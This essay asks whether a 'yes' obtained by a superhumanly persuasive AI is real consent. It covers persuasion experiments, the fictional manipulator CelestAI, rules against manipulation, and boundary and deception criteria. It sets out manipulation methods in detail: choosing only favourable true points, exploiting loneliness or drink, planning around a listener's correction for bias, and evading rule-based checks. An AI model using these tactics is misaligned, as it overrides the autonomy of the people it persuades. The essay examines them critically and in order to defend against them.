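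Fading would help Mara only if nobody acted on her yes while the effect was strongest. Her AI also had three weeks, so it could renew the effect before it faded. The evidence on repeated contact is thin and mixed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that over a month of conversations about misinformation, people's agreement with the AI rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent, while their independent thinking stayed at around 7 percent. But *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the AI's influence diminished as people got used to its style. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that changes of position became steadily rarer within a single long conversation, and that most people kept their position after about twenty turns.

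Long studies also lose the participants who most resemble people who refuse to talk to AI. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) registered 2,644 Italian adults for weekly conversations with AI about climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics, but only 814 completed all four sessions. Anyone who disliked arguing with a machine could stop, so results from those who finished may apply poorly to people who would rather not talk to one at all.

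Two longer trials looked at matters closer to people's own lives. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with an AI agent or by writing in a journal. Those who talked with the agent ended up less committed to their career plans, although its role was to guide their reflection. In the 28-day trial behind *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT every day, and researchers asked them before and after whom they would turn to with personal problems. ChatGPT's support shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen it. If three weeks with an AI changed whom Mara confides in, that might matter more than any argument it gave her.

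### From a policy opinion to a settled refusal

None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade someone to accept a change to their own mind that they had firmly refused. They mostly measured average shifts in policy opinions, or small gifts, after about 15 minutes. A participant who moves from 45 to 58 on a policy question counts as a new supporter without giving anything up, whereas Mara would give up her home and possibly some of the things she cares about.

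There is some evidence that people like her would be harder to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. A person who has defended a refusal for ten years probably knows her reasons well. But the lead was larger among people who began with less favourable views (8.7 points, against 3.7 among those with more favourable views), perhaps partly because their views had more room to change. All the participants had agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger.

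Results are mixed for more personal or high-stakes decisions. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), neither AI nor human advice changed how people divided a possible £97 prize between themselves and a charity. A field experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Only 17 percent used it, but months later the rate of diagnostic testing in the whole group was still 1.6 percentage points higher, while an initial fall in prescribing had faded. These studies tested advice and information, and an AI that was trying to persuade people might have had a larger effect.

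Averages can also hide a small chance of complete conversion, which is what matters most to a refuser. Suppose an AI completely converts one settled refuser in 100 and doesn't move the other 99. An experiment would find an average shift in opinion of about one point at most, which researchers might well miss. But with weekly requests, as in the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of conversion per conversation is enough to convert nearly everyone over ten years.

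The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, but that evidence of their effects in the real world remains limited. Hackenburg and colleagues have since extended the comparison to experts. The report gives several reasons why persuasion might be harder outside the laboratory: reaching people often costs more than producing the message, people have more to lose by changing their minds, and they hear competing views. Only the second clearly protects Mara. She came to the AI willingly, so reaching her cost nothing, and she will hear competing views only if someone arranges it.

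### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Superhuman persuasion in the extreme sense, meaning persuasion that nobody can resist, would need a much larger advantage over human persuaders than anyone has measured. People disagree about whether a superintelligent system could achieve it.

One reason to expect AI systems to be much more persuasive than people is that no human persuader suits every listener. A charming preacher who persuades one person may irritate another, who might have trusted a dry accountant. A system that could play either part would persuade more people than either of them, even if it used only techniques that humans already have. A commenter on the blog post *slightly super persuasion will do* adds that a system able to simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and then use whichever worked best. The post itself argues that even a small advantage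 over humans could be enough, because an AI can work through human allies. For example, if a woman resisted the AI's arguments, it could first persuade her sister, who could then help persuade her.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that people will believe advanced AI mainly because believing it is usually in their interest. If Mara had asked the AI about her crops and her blood pressure for years, and it had always been right, she would need a strong reason to doubt it when it told her that enhancement would suit her. None of the experiments with strangers measured that kind of trust.

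Another commenter on the blog post suggests that AI may have less room to surpass the best humans at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution optimised people heavily for persuading one another but not for mathematics. The same commenter notes that feedback on persuasion is slow, since a system can check a proof at once but may need months to learn whether a change of heart lasted. The post also reports a friend's objection that people and societies, unlike software, adapt to new tricks. These points are reasonable, but evolution prepared people to resist speakers of roughly their own ability, and societies may adapt too slowly to protect the first people the AI approaches.

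The measurements give some support to a ceiling, at least for short conversations. In the coaching experiment, roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If that pattern continued, another tripling would add about 4 more, but at the AI's usual length per claim the listener would have to read some 5,700 words in 14 minutes, faster than most people can read. Larger models also help only gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.8 points, so a thousandfold increase would add a little over 5. However, it also cites studies in which training a model on whether it had convinced people made it even more persuasive, and it describes both a sharp rise and a plateau as possible.

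The evidence for a ceiling on persuasion is therefore strongest for a single conversation with a stranger who relies on volume. The arguments for much stronger persuasion concern long acquaintance, detailed knowledge of one person and help from people she trusts. The first two fit Mara's three weeks with the AI fairly well, so 13 points is not a reliable upper limit on how much such an AI could influence her.

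Someone judging her consent doesn't have to settle all of this dispute. Suppose the valley's AI got a yes from 60 percent of residents instead of 99, and succeeded equally often with those who would have wanted enhancement anyway and those who wouldn't. Many more people would refuse and stay as they were, but a yes would still be no evidence that the person would have wanted enhancement without the AI's persuasion.

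## Rules for the persuader, and why honesty is not enough

If the AI that spoke to Mara was too persuasive for ordinary safeguards, one remedy is to restrict how it may try to persuade her. Banning AI persuasion is impractical. Burtell and Woodside point out in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that nearly anything might persuade somebody of something. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that diners will think better of Thailand. A ban would therefore have to cover a large share of all AI or leave many loopholes. It would also stop Mara from asking an AI about enhancement, which she has every right to do.

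### A persuader that keeps to its rules

In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, a games studio builds an AI to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The AI, which readers usually call CelestAI, aims to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It learns to upload people into the game, which destroys their bodies. It may not coerce anyone into uploading, it needs a person's stated consent before it uploads or alters them, and it may tell the studio's employees only what it believes to be true. It follows these rules, and nearly everyone on Earth ends up in the game.

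The fan-run wiki TV Tropes describes how this happens. CelestAI persuades David, a lonely young man, by dwelling on his failures at dating. Lars, who works at the studio and despises the game, agrees after one virtual beer, and the story hints that CelestAI put a large dose of alcohol into his blood. The consent rule doesn't require people to be informed or sober, so saying the right words is enough. As people with essential jobs upload, ordinary life breaks down and Lars's money buys less and less. When he calls this coercion, CelestAI replies that it isn't coercion under the definition it was given. After a miserable month in the game, he asks why CelestAI didn't lead him to decide for himself to have his mind altered, and it stares at him until he realises that it has.

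The essay *MLP*, a review of the cartoon, reports that readers of the story split about evenly between seeing a utopia and a particularly horrifying dystopia. They also disagree about consent. Lars's case is fairly easy because, as TV Tropes notes, most legal and ethical systems would not count a drunk man's agreement. The cases of people who uploaded while sober are harder to judge. In one online discussion, a reader argued that CelestAI changes only people's plans, by giving them chosen information, and leaves their values alone. Another replied that it changes what they want through what it leaves out, how it tells the story and how it rearranges their lives. In a forum thread also called *Friendship is Optimal*, another science-fiction writer said that a benevolent machine in the writer's own fictional universe would happily offer the same life, but with "rather tighter consent rules".

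### Tightening the rules

The table lists six rules that someone could impose on a persuader, roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

| Rule | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No coercion | Threats and force | Making refusal costly without threatening anyone |
| No falsehood | Lies | Omissions and slanted truths |
| Disclosure of identity and aim | Posing as a human or a neutral adviser | Influence that works on people who know about it |
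| No exploitation of weaknesses | Using drink, fear or loneliness | A series of fair arguments chosen for one listener |
| Balanced presentation | Giving only one side | Choosing which points stand for each side |
| No stake in the answer | Any motive to push for a yes | Influence that nobody intended |

CelestAI obeys the first rule because its definition of coercion is narrow. Suppose Mara's enhanced neighbours buy the valley's only clinic, close it, and then offer her treatment on their side of the border. Nobody has threatened her, but she now loses medical care if she refuses. A better rule would forbid the persuader, and whoever runs it, from making a refuser's life worse to get consent. Someone would still have to judge what her life would have been like without their interference. If half the valley's young people leave because they prefer living elsewhere, Mara is lonelier, but nobody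 has arranged that to make her agree. A reviewer would also need evidence of what the neighbours did outside the conversation, because the clinic's closure would not appear in any transcript.

Rules against falsehood can be narrow or broad. Burtell and Woodside, drawing on earlier work, describe narrow truthfulness as avoiding statements the system could have recognised as too likely to be false. Broad truthfulness also forbids using true statements to mislead, and requires the system to be informative and to express the right amount of confidence. They think the broad version is probably more desirable and the narrow one more feasible. The narrow version is still worth having, because Mara could hardly consent to an operation if the AI had lied about the risks. But a good persuader needs few lies. TV Tropes notes that CelestAI rarely lies outright, because people might stop trusting it.

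Vague praise is another gap. Burtell and Woodside report that America's Federal Trade Commission doesn't evaluate claims such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers know not to take them seriously from an advertiser. People may take such claims much more seriously when they come from an assistant they trust.

Requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI stops it from passing as human. In 2022 Cicero, an AI built by Meta, came first in an online tournament of the negotiation game Diplomacy, and its 21 human opponents learned only afterwards what it was. But an AI can still persuade people who know it isn't human. Telling people the AI's aim is more useful, because they can then allow for bias, but some systems influence people without anyone intending it. Burtell and Woodside give the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the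 company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never intended.

The rule against exploiting weaknesses would have protected Lars from the use of alcohol and David from the use of his loneliness, but it is hard to decide what counts as a weakness. One of the readers who argued about CelestAI thought it fair to tell people new facts, point out that their preferences conflict or offer them new moral arguments, but not to hum a tune that happens to overwrite a preference. The other answered that nobody's preferences are fully consistent. A capable persuader could use those inconsistencies to lead a person almost anywhere in small steps, each of them fair. If that is right, the rule won't stop a patient persuader, but it is still worth having against cruder methods.

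### The arithmetic of selective truth

An invented example shows how much a speaker can sway someone just by choosing which true things to say. Suppose 40 true considerations bear on whether enhancement would be good for Mara, 20 for it and 20 against. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Log-odds are convenient because the shifts from independent pieces of evidence add up. Each consideration shifts Mara's log-odds by 0.2, up or down.

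Mara starts out 10 percent confident that enhancement would be good for her, a log-odds of about −2.2. If she hears all 40 considerations, they cancel out and she stays at 10 percent. If the AI tells her only the 20 favourable ones and she takes them at face value, her log-odds rise by 20 × 0.2 = 4, to about 1.8, and she ends up 86 percent confident. The 20 unfavourable ones alone would take her down to 0.2 percent. The AI tells her nothing false in either case.

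Twenty considerations would not take long to present, since the AI persuaders in the British policy experiments made more claims than that in a single short conversation. Real considerations overlap, so Mara should give the tenth argument about living longer less weight than the first. That would reduce the 86 percent, but the persuader's selection of facts would still have moved her, even though the full set would not have.

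A listener who knows about the selection can sometimes correct for it. If Mara knows that there are 40 considerations of equal weight and that the AI is giving her every favourable one, she can infer that the missing 20 are unfavourable and return to 10 percent. Economists call this reasoning unravelling. The listener assumes that whatever an interested party leaves out counts against that party's case. This works well when the listener knows what there is to leave out, as when a car buyer sees that three pages are missing from the service record the dealer hands over.

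Mara doesn't know how many considerations there are. If she guesses 30, she will allow for ten missing objections instead of 20 and end up at 45 percent. She could protect herself by ignoring everything the AI tells her, but then it could not inform her even if 35 of the 40 considerations were favourable. An AI that can predict how she will correct for its bias can also plan around it, perhaps by volunteering a few objections so that she thinks she is hearing both sides.

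### Balance, and having nothing to gain

A rule of balanced presentation would require the AI to give Mara the case against enhancement as well as the case for it. Nobody could list every consideration, so the AI would have to choose some for each side, and it could influence her a lot through that choice. Suppose ten of the considerations on each side are strong, each shifting the log-odds by 0.35, and ten are weak, each shifting them by 0.05. The average shift is still 0.2, and all 40 still cancel out. But if the AI presents the ten strongest points in favour and the ten weakest against, Mara goes from 10 percent to 69 percent after hearing an equal number of true points from each side.

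To enforce balance, someone has to judge which arguments are strong, and the best-informed judges of enhancement are likely to be enhanced people or AI systems. Letting people who have refused enhancement choose the arguments against it would partly solve this, since they have good reason to pick strong ones. Balance can also mislead when the evidence strongly favors one side. A family asking whether a contaminated well is safe to drink from shouldn't get equal numbers of arguments for and against.

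The last rule would require that the persuader gain nothing when someone consents. It would bar a community that wants recruits from running the AI that advises possible recruits, and a clinic that earns money from each operation from running the AI that advises possible patients. The rule would have to cover the AI's own goals as well as its owner's finances. CelestAI doesn't need money, but it satisfies people's values most fully once it has uploaded them, so it always has a reason to seek their consent.

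Someone who cares about Mara will also prefer one answer if they think it is better for her. Excluding all such advisers would leave her with only those who don't care what happens to her. It seems better to forbid advisers from having a stake in the answer itself but allow concern for her welfare, though CelestAI would say that her welfare is its concern. A designer could at least check whether the AI's training rewarded it more for a yes than for a no, and whether anybody's income depends on the answer.

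Even an AI with no stake has to choose the order and wording of its points. Like the babysitter in Kumar's example, it could unintentionally determine Mara's answer through those choices.

### Rules that exist now

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

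CelestAI's treatment of Lars looks like a clear violation of the Act, but Mara would have a harder time using it. A court might not regard selecting true statements as a deceptive technique. She would also need to show significant harm, and if she enjoyed her enhanced life, the only harm might be that someone else had in effect made the decision for her. The Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include being far less capable than the persuader.

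AI developers have written their own rules, some of which cover more of what an AI says in conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, prohibits Claude from lying or deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant. As a test, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

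These rules would forbid much of what CelestAI does. They fit less well when the persuader is open about its methods and everything the listener believes is true, but she has heard far more of one side. Under the constitution, Claude should share relevant information by default, but other considerations can outweigh this, including the deployer's legitimate business reasons. An enhanced community might claim such a reason for not mentioning the drawbacks of enhancement. Anthropic also notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

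OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the company had reorganised the spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Versions from 2025 addressed selective truth by forbidding the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or the omission of viewpoints. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

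The words "of its own" matter in Mara's case because the agenda would belong to the community that deployed the AI. OpenAI lets developers direct their applications within limits it sets, and it isn't obvious whether those limits would allow recruiting refusers. Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the Spec's new examples are too easy to show what the model should do in difficult cases.

### Training a model to follow the rules

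CelestAI never breaks its rules, because its makers programmed them in. Developers train today's models instead of programming their behaviour, so they can only test whether a model has learned a rule.

Some of the results are encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the models' scores on that test, but not on separate audits. So if Mara's neighbours showed her their AI's excellent score on a manipulation test, she should ask whether its training had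 included similar questions.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less optimistic. In a December 2026 note on his team's priorities, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some kinds of training may generalize well while many do not. But three weeks of conversation about giving up an ordinary human life is very different from most of a model's training, so good behaviour elsewhere is weak evidence of how it would treat Mara.

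OpenAI has published its own tests, designed by Guo and Wolfe, to measure how well models follow the Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec's October version and that it is exploring new training methods (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026).

Selective truth-telling is probably harder to train away than lying. A trainer can check a false statement against the facts, but a slanted selection of true ones may look fine in any single conversation. Suppose the AI talks about longer life to a refuser who is afraid of dying, and about mathematics to one who loves puzzles. Each answer is sensible, and only someone who compared hundreds of conversations would notice that the AI always gave reasons to accept and hardly ever mentioned reasons to refuse.

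Burtell and Woodside warn that training for honesty could also encourage self-deception, in which a model comes to believe false things and then reports them sincerely. An AI that sincerely overrated enhancement would pass a test of honesty and still mislead Mara.

All of this assumes that the persuader's developer wants it to follow the rules. Burtell and Woodside point out that once a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are published or stolen, others can copy and run it. A community that badly wanted Mara to say yes could train the rules out of such a model.

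## Defining the boundary around a person's mind

A capable persuader can look for whatever a list of forbidden actions leaves out. Some AI safety researchers start from the person instead. If they could define precisely where Mara ends and the outside world begins, they could forbid an AI to interfere, by any method, with anything inside that boundary.

### Protecting people without knowing what they want

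The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, have done much to develop this idea, as has Chris Lakin, who has collected and explained their work. Their examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence and a national border, and many writers on the subject say "membrane" instead of "boundary". Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, points out that someone can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without finding out what it prefers. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Critch, who aims to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences", and davidad, who thinks that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is a far less ambitious goal for an AI than serving human values.

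The idea should appeal to refusers. An AI that tries to satisfy Mara's preferences can succeed by changing them, and one that serves her extrapolated preferences (what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer) can overrule her refusal. An AI that protects her boundary doesn't need to do either. Lakin promises only minimal safety. If Mara's boundary holds, she stays alive and in control of what is inside it, but her life may still go badly. Lakin also thinks an intact mental boundary protects people from manipulation. This claim matters most for Mara's consent, and it depends on what counts as crossing a mental boundary.

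### Measuring what leaks in

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, bases a definition of a boundary on a statistical idea called the Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of things that separates two parts of the world, so that if you know its state, you learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. For example, suppose a prisoner's only news from outside comes in letters. If you know the prisoner's state of mind and have read today's letter, further facts about the outside world won't help you predict what the prisoner will think next.

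Critch divides the world at each time t into four parts.

| Symbol | Part of the world | In Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Vₜ | The inside, which Critch calls the viscera | Her beliefs, wishes and memories |
| Aₜ | The active boundary, which the inside mostly controls | What she says and does |
| Pₜ | The passive boundary, which the outside mostly controls | What reaches her eyes and ears |
| Eₜ | The environment | Everything else, including the AI |

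The measure of how much gets in without passing through the senses is called infiltration:

Infil(φ) = Aggₜ Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Mut is conditional mutual information, which here means the average number of bits that someone who already knows Mara's present thoughts, actions and perceptions would learn about her next thoughts and actions from the environment. φ is a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and Agg combines the results for different times, for example by taking their average or maximum. If infiltration is zero, the environment adds no information about what she will think and do next beyond what is in her present state and perceptions. Critch defines exfiltration similarly, as information that leaves the mind other than through the person's actions.

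Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an implant in Mara's brain makes her answer yes for heads and no for tails. She doesn't see or hear the toss. Knowing her thoughts and perceptions doesn't help you guess her answer, but knowing how the coin landed tells you what it is. Infiltration at that moment is one bit, so the measure correctly registers an intrusion.

Suppose instead that Mara has no implant, and a speaker tosses the coin and tells her to accept or refuse depending on how it lands. She hears the message perfectly and adopts it. Her answer still matches the coin every time, so the speaker controls her as completely as the implant did. But anyone who knows what she heard can predict her answer, and learning how the coin landed wouldn't improve the prediction. In symbols, Vₜ₊₁ = Pₜ, so once Pₜ is known, Eₜ has no uncertainty left to remove and infiltration is zero.

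Testing for exfiltration doesn't help either. A persuader can build a detailed model of Mara from her replies, but those replies are actions, and what her actions reveal doesn't count as a leak.

The zero is correct in Critch's mathematics, because perception is supposed to let the world affect us. A measure that included everything people learn through their senses would count every conversation as an intrusion. But the zero also means that Lakin's inference from low infiltration to freedom from manipulation fails for superhuman persuasion, the case that matters most here.

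Using the measure against implants would also require choosing Agg and φ carefully. If Agg averages over 10,000 moments, the coin-controlled implant scores only 0.0001 bits, whereas taking the maximum still gives the full bit. If the implant makes Mara say yes in every history that φ includes, infiltration is again zero, because mutual information requires variation and her answer never varies. So φ would have to include histories in which the implant does something else.

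In Critch's full definition, the inside and the boundary also follow a decision rule, which takes a person's present thoughts, actions and perceptions and gives the probabilities of what she will think and do next. To survive, in Critch's sense, she must make choices that keep this rule a good description of her. A rule that fitted Mara before an enhancement would probably fit her badly afterwards, so the definition might count the operation as a threat to her survival even if it was her own idea and nobody had ever tried to persuade her.

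### A test based on prediction

In a comment on Lakin's 2024 post, davidad proposes a different test, which compares a normal model of a person with rival models. In the normal model, the outside world affects her only through the usual channels. The rivals divide the world up in the same way but let anything outside affect anything inside. An act pierces her boundary if it makes the normal model predict worse, relative to the best rival, than it would have without the act.

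Another commenter had asked about some awkward cases. The table summarises davidad's answers.

| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking and distracting someone | Probably not | Speech uses the senses in the normal way |
| Making a sound that causes damage, or using certain extreme stimuli | Yes | The normal model doesn't work under such conditions |
| Encasing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | The model assumes that people can walk to nearby streets |
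| Destroying someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs separate goals, such as providing food and water |
| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by an ad she has just seen | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency but did not corrupt it |
| Showing her the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad affects her as ordinary human contact would |

By the reasoning in the food case, Mara's neighbours could buy and close the valley's only clinic without piercing anyone's boundary. The answer about the bad trade leaves another gap, because an enhanced community could let someone else do the advertising and then make the offer itself.

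For persuasion, the result depends on how detailed the normal model is. Suppose it is based on records of human visitors, who persuaded 5 percent of people who had settled on refusing, while the AI persuades 99 percent. The model's average error is then about 4.3 bits per listener, compared with 0.1 for a rival model that lets the speaker's aim act directly on the listener's decision. By this test, the AI has pierced the listeners' boundaries. If the normal model is instead as good as the AI's own model of Mara, it correctly predicts from the AI's words that she will say yes. The rival can then hardly do better, so by the same test the AI has not pierced her boundary.

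The test therefore needs a fairly crude model, based on how people usually affect one another. This model would flag some superhuman persuasion, but also an unusually clear teacher. It would miss a persuader of ordinary strength who asked every week for ten years, because each conversation would be ordinary. What is ordinary will also change. Once people have grown up talking to persuasive AI, a model based on their lives will predict that the AI succeeds.

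davidad admits that persuasion is "a weak point" of the boundaries concept and notes that familiar kinds of advertising are already pretty bad. In his view boundaries need extra criteria to prevent psychological harm, including harm from superpersuasion. He suggests either forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all or using a criterion for deception that the blogger Mariven has proposed.

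### Deception as expected misinformation

Mariven (2026), in *A Criteron for Deception*, defines deception as "misinformation on expectation". A speaker deceives a listener if she expects her statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth, as she understands it. In symbols, a statement s is deceptive if

E[−ln q(ω | s)] > E[−ln q(ω)]

Here ω is the true state of the world, q(ω) is the probability the listener gives it before hearing the statement, and q(ω | s) is the probability he gives it afterwards. The speaker doesn't know these for certain, so E averages over what she thinks likely. The surprisal, −ln q, is larger the less likely the listener thought the truth was.

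This criterion counts much selective truth-telling as deception, even though rules against lying allow it. In the earlier example, Mara heard only the 20 true points in favour of enhancement, and her confidence rose from 10 to 86 percent. If the AI knows all 40 points and puts the chance at 10 percent, it should expect her surprisal on that question to rise from 0.3 to 1.8, so under this criterion it has deceived her.

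Mariven applies the criterion to any system that models the world and its listeners and uses those models to decide what to tell them, so nobody has to show that the AI intended to mislead the person. This is an advantage over Noggle's test, which depends on the influencer's aims.

An earlier version of the definition depended on whether the speaker expected the listener's beliefs to move further from her own. Mariven's counterexample is a patient who describes heart symptoms to a cardiologist. The patient expects the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that the patient currently thinks unlikely, and so expects their beliefs to move further apart. But the patient also expects the cardiologist to end up closer to the truth, which is why describing the symptoms isn't deceptive.

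The criterion offers much less protection against an AI that believes what it is arguing for. Suppose the AI is 90 percent confident that enhancement would be good for Mara, and makes the same 20 points to her. It should now expect her surprisal to fall from 2.1 to 0.3, so the criterion no longer counts them as deceptive. Her consent may still depend entirely on which facts the AI picked, and the AI could be wrong.

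An AI could also get around the criterion if a reviewer applied it to all of a listener's beliefs at once. The AI could give Mara hundreds of accurate details about the operation and one misleading impression of what life is like afterwards, and still leave her better informed overall. A reviewer should apply the criterion separately to each question that matters to her decision. The reviewer would also need to know what the AI believes, which may be hard to find out. davidad adds that the criterion treats mental states as beliefs about the world, which isn't wholly accurate. An AI might change how much Mara cares about her sister without changing any belief that a reviewer could check.

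### Whether a precise boundary is possible

One commenter on Lakin's 2024 post doubts that any reasonably precise definition of the boundary could be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. A narrow boundary would leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone without crossing it, such as killing their family, an example Lakin's critics give. A boundary wide enough to prevent all such harm would cover so much of the world that people would cross one another's boundaries constantly. They would then have to decide which crossings each person had implicitly agreed to, so protection would depend entirely on a theory of consent.

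The discussion of cells on the same page shows the difficulty in a simpler case. A cell generally lets viruses in, as it lets in nutrients, rather than having its membrane broken through. The commenter who raised the example couldn't see how to tell the two apart without mentioning what the cell prefers. Similarly, good and bad arguments both reach Mara as sentences she understands, and how they reach her doesn't show which kind they are.

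Another commenter replies that nobody has proved the objection holds for every possible boundary. That is fair, but the commenter also grants that someone would have to work out each being's own rules for which interactions are acceptable, and doubts that this can be done without extrapolating what the being wants. If it can't, boundaries can't replace preferences, though they may still be a useful part of a theory that includes preferences.

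A more practical reply is that people can choose a boundary where they can't discover one. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue between davidad and Lakin, notes that laws and customs already set the limits of property and of towns, and that these vary widely. The same commenter asks how much ethanol one person may feed another before it becomes a violation. There is no exact natural answer, but a country can set a legal limit for drivers and enforce it. A valley could likewise limit AI persuasion, for example to a number of hours a month, without claiming that the limit marks where anyone's mind really ends. This gives up on finding a boundary that everyone could recognise without agreeing on values, but it may be good enough for many purposes. However, a clever persuader could stay within the limit and still get its way.

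### Influence over what an AI wants for a person

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals it would be safe to give a very powerful AI, thinks this weakness is fatal if the AI wants to harm someone. In a comment on Lakin's 2024 post, Cederborg imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve and remembers enough about him to create minds that Steve would care about. Bob then makes those minds suffer and never tells Steve, so nothing crosses Steve's boundary. A rule could forbid this trick, but a much cleverer attacker would find others that no human could think of. Cederborg compares patching the rules to patching holes in a box meant to hold a superintelligent AI, where closing every hole people can find gives them little reason to feel safe.

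One reply is that engineers often make things safe with simple barriers that don't depend on foreseeing every attack. Another commenter on the post gives the example of a nuclear weapon with a plug that someone can pull out, leaving gaps throughout the detonation circuit. This is safer than software that checks a code. The nearest equivalent for Mara would be to have no contact with the AI, which is much cruder than a boundary that separates good influence from bad.

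Cederborg would rather make sure that the AI never wants to harm Steve. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg suggests modifying one version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated preferences. The modified AI would take a preference about Steve into account only if the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone else.

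*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) gives an example close to the situation of refusers. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer him to be a person who doesn't, and this is their only disagreement. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, while one that gives each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them it adopts will leave him alone. If we replace knuckle-cracking with living unenhanced, Dave is in the same position as Mara, surrounded by people who would all prefer her to be different.

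For Mara, however, the 2023 rule has a large gap in each half. Her neighbours want her to be enhanced for her own good, so their wish probably counts as concern for her well-being. If it doesn't, they need her approval, which a persuasive AI can get. The rule would protect her better if it excluded other people's ideas of her good whenever she had rejected them, and counted only approval she gave before the persuasion. Cederborg regards the kind of influence the rule gives a person as necessary for safety, but not sufficient.

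The objection and the remedy are also limited in scope. Cederborg accepts that boundaries may be useful against AI systems that aren't trying to hurt anyone. The AI that spoke to Mara wished her well, but the objection still partly applies, since an AI that wants her agreement has a reason to look for gaps in the rules. The remedy depends on who builds the AI, because the valley can't decide which preferences its neighbours' AI adopts unless the neighbours agree or some higher authority forces them to.

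### Consent to a crossing

Any sensible theory of boundaries must allow some crossings. In the dialogue with Lakin, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut into her body to remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgeon, and the patient could do nothing about it. Critch's fuller idea, boundary protocols, would let people permit such crossings, but davidad said in 2024 that he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. In the 2023 compilation, Lakin replies to a similar example that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, although consent doesn't excuse every violation.

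Critch sketches how permission might work using the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, which open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Alex doesn't violate Bailey's boundary as long as Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and is what opens the boundary.

This works well for the surgeon because the patient agrees before the cut, so the cut can't have caused her consent. In Mara's case the boundary is crossed twice, first by the AI's messages and then by the operation. Her consent is supposed to permit the operation, but the messages produced that consent. In the example with the coin, suppose the message tells Mara either to accept surgery or to refuse it. Her decision rule is to do what she hears, so it operates throughout. By Critch's standard she has opened her own boundary, even though the coin determined whether the surgeon would cut.

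Mara's choice to talk to the AI doesn't show that she permitted the messages too, because agreeing to a conversation isn't agreeing to whatever the other party can get you to say by the end of it.

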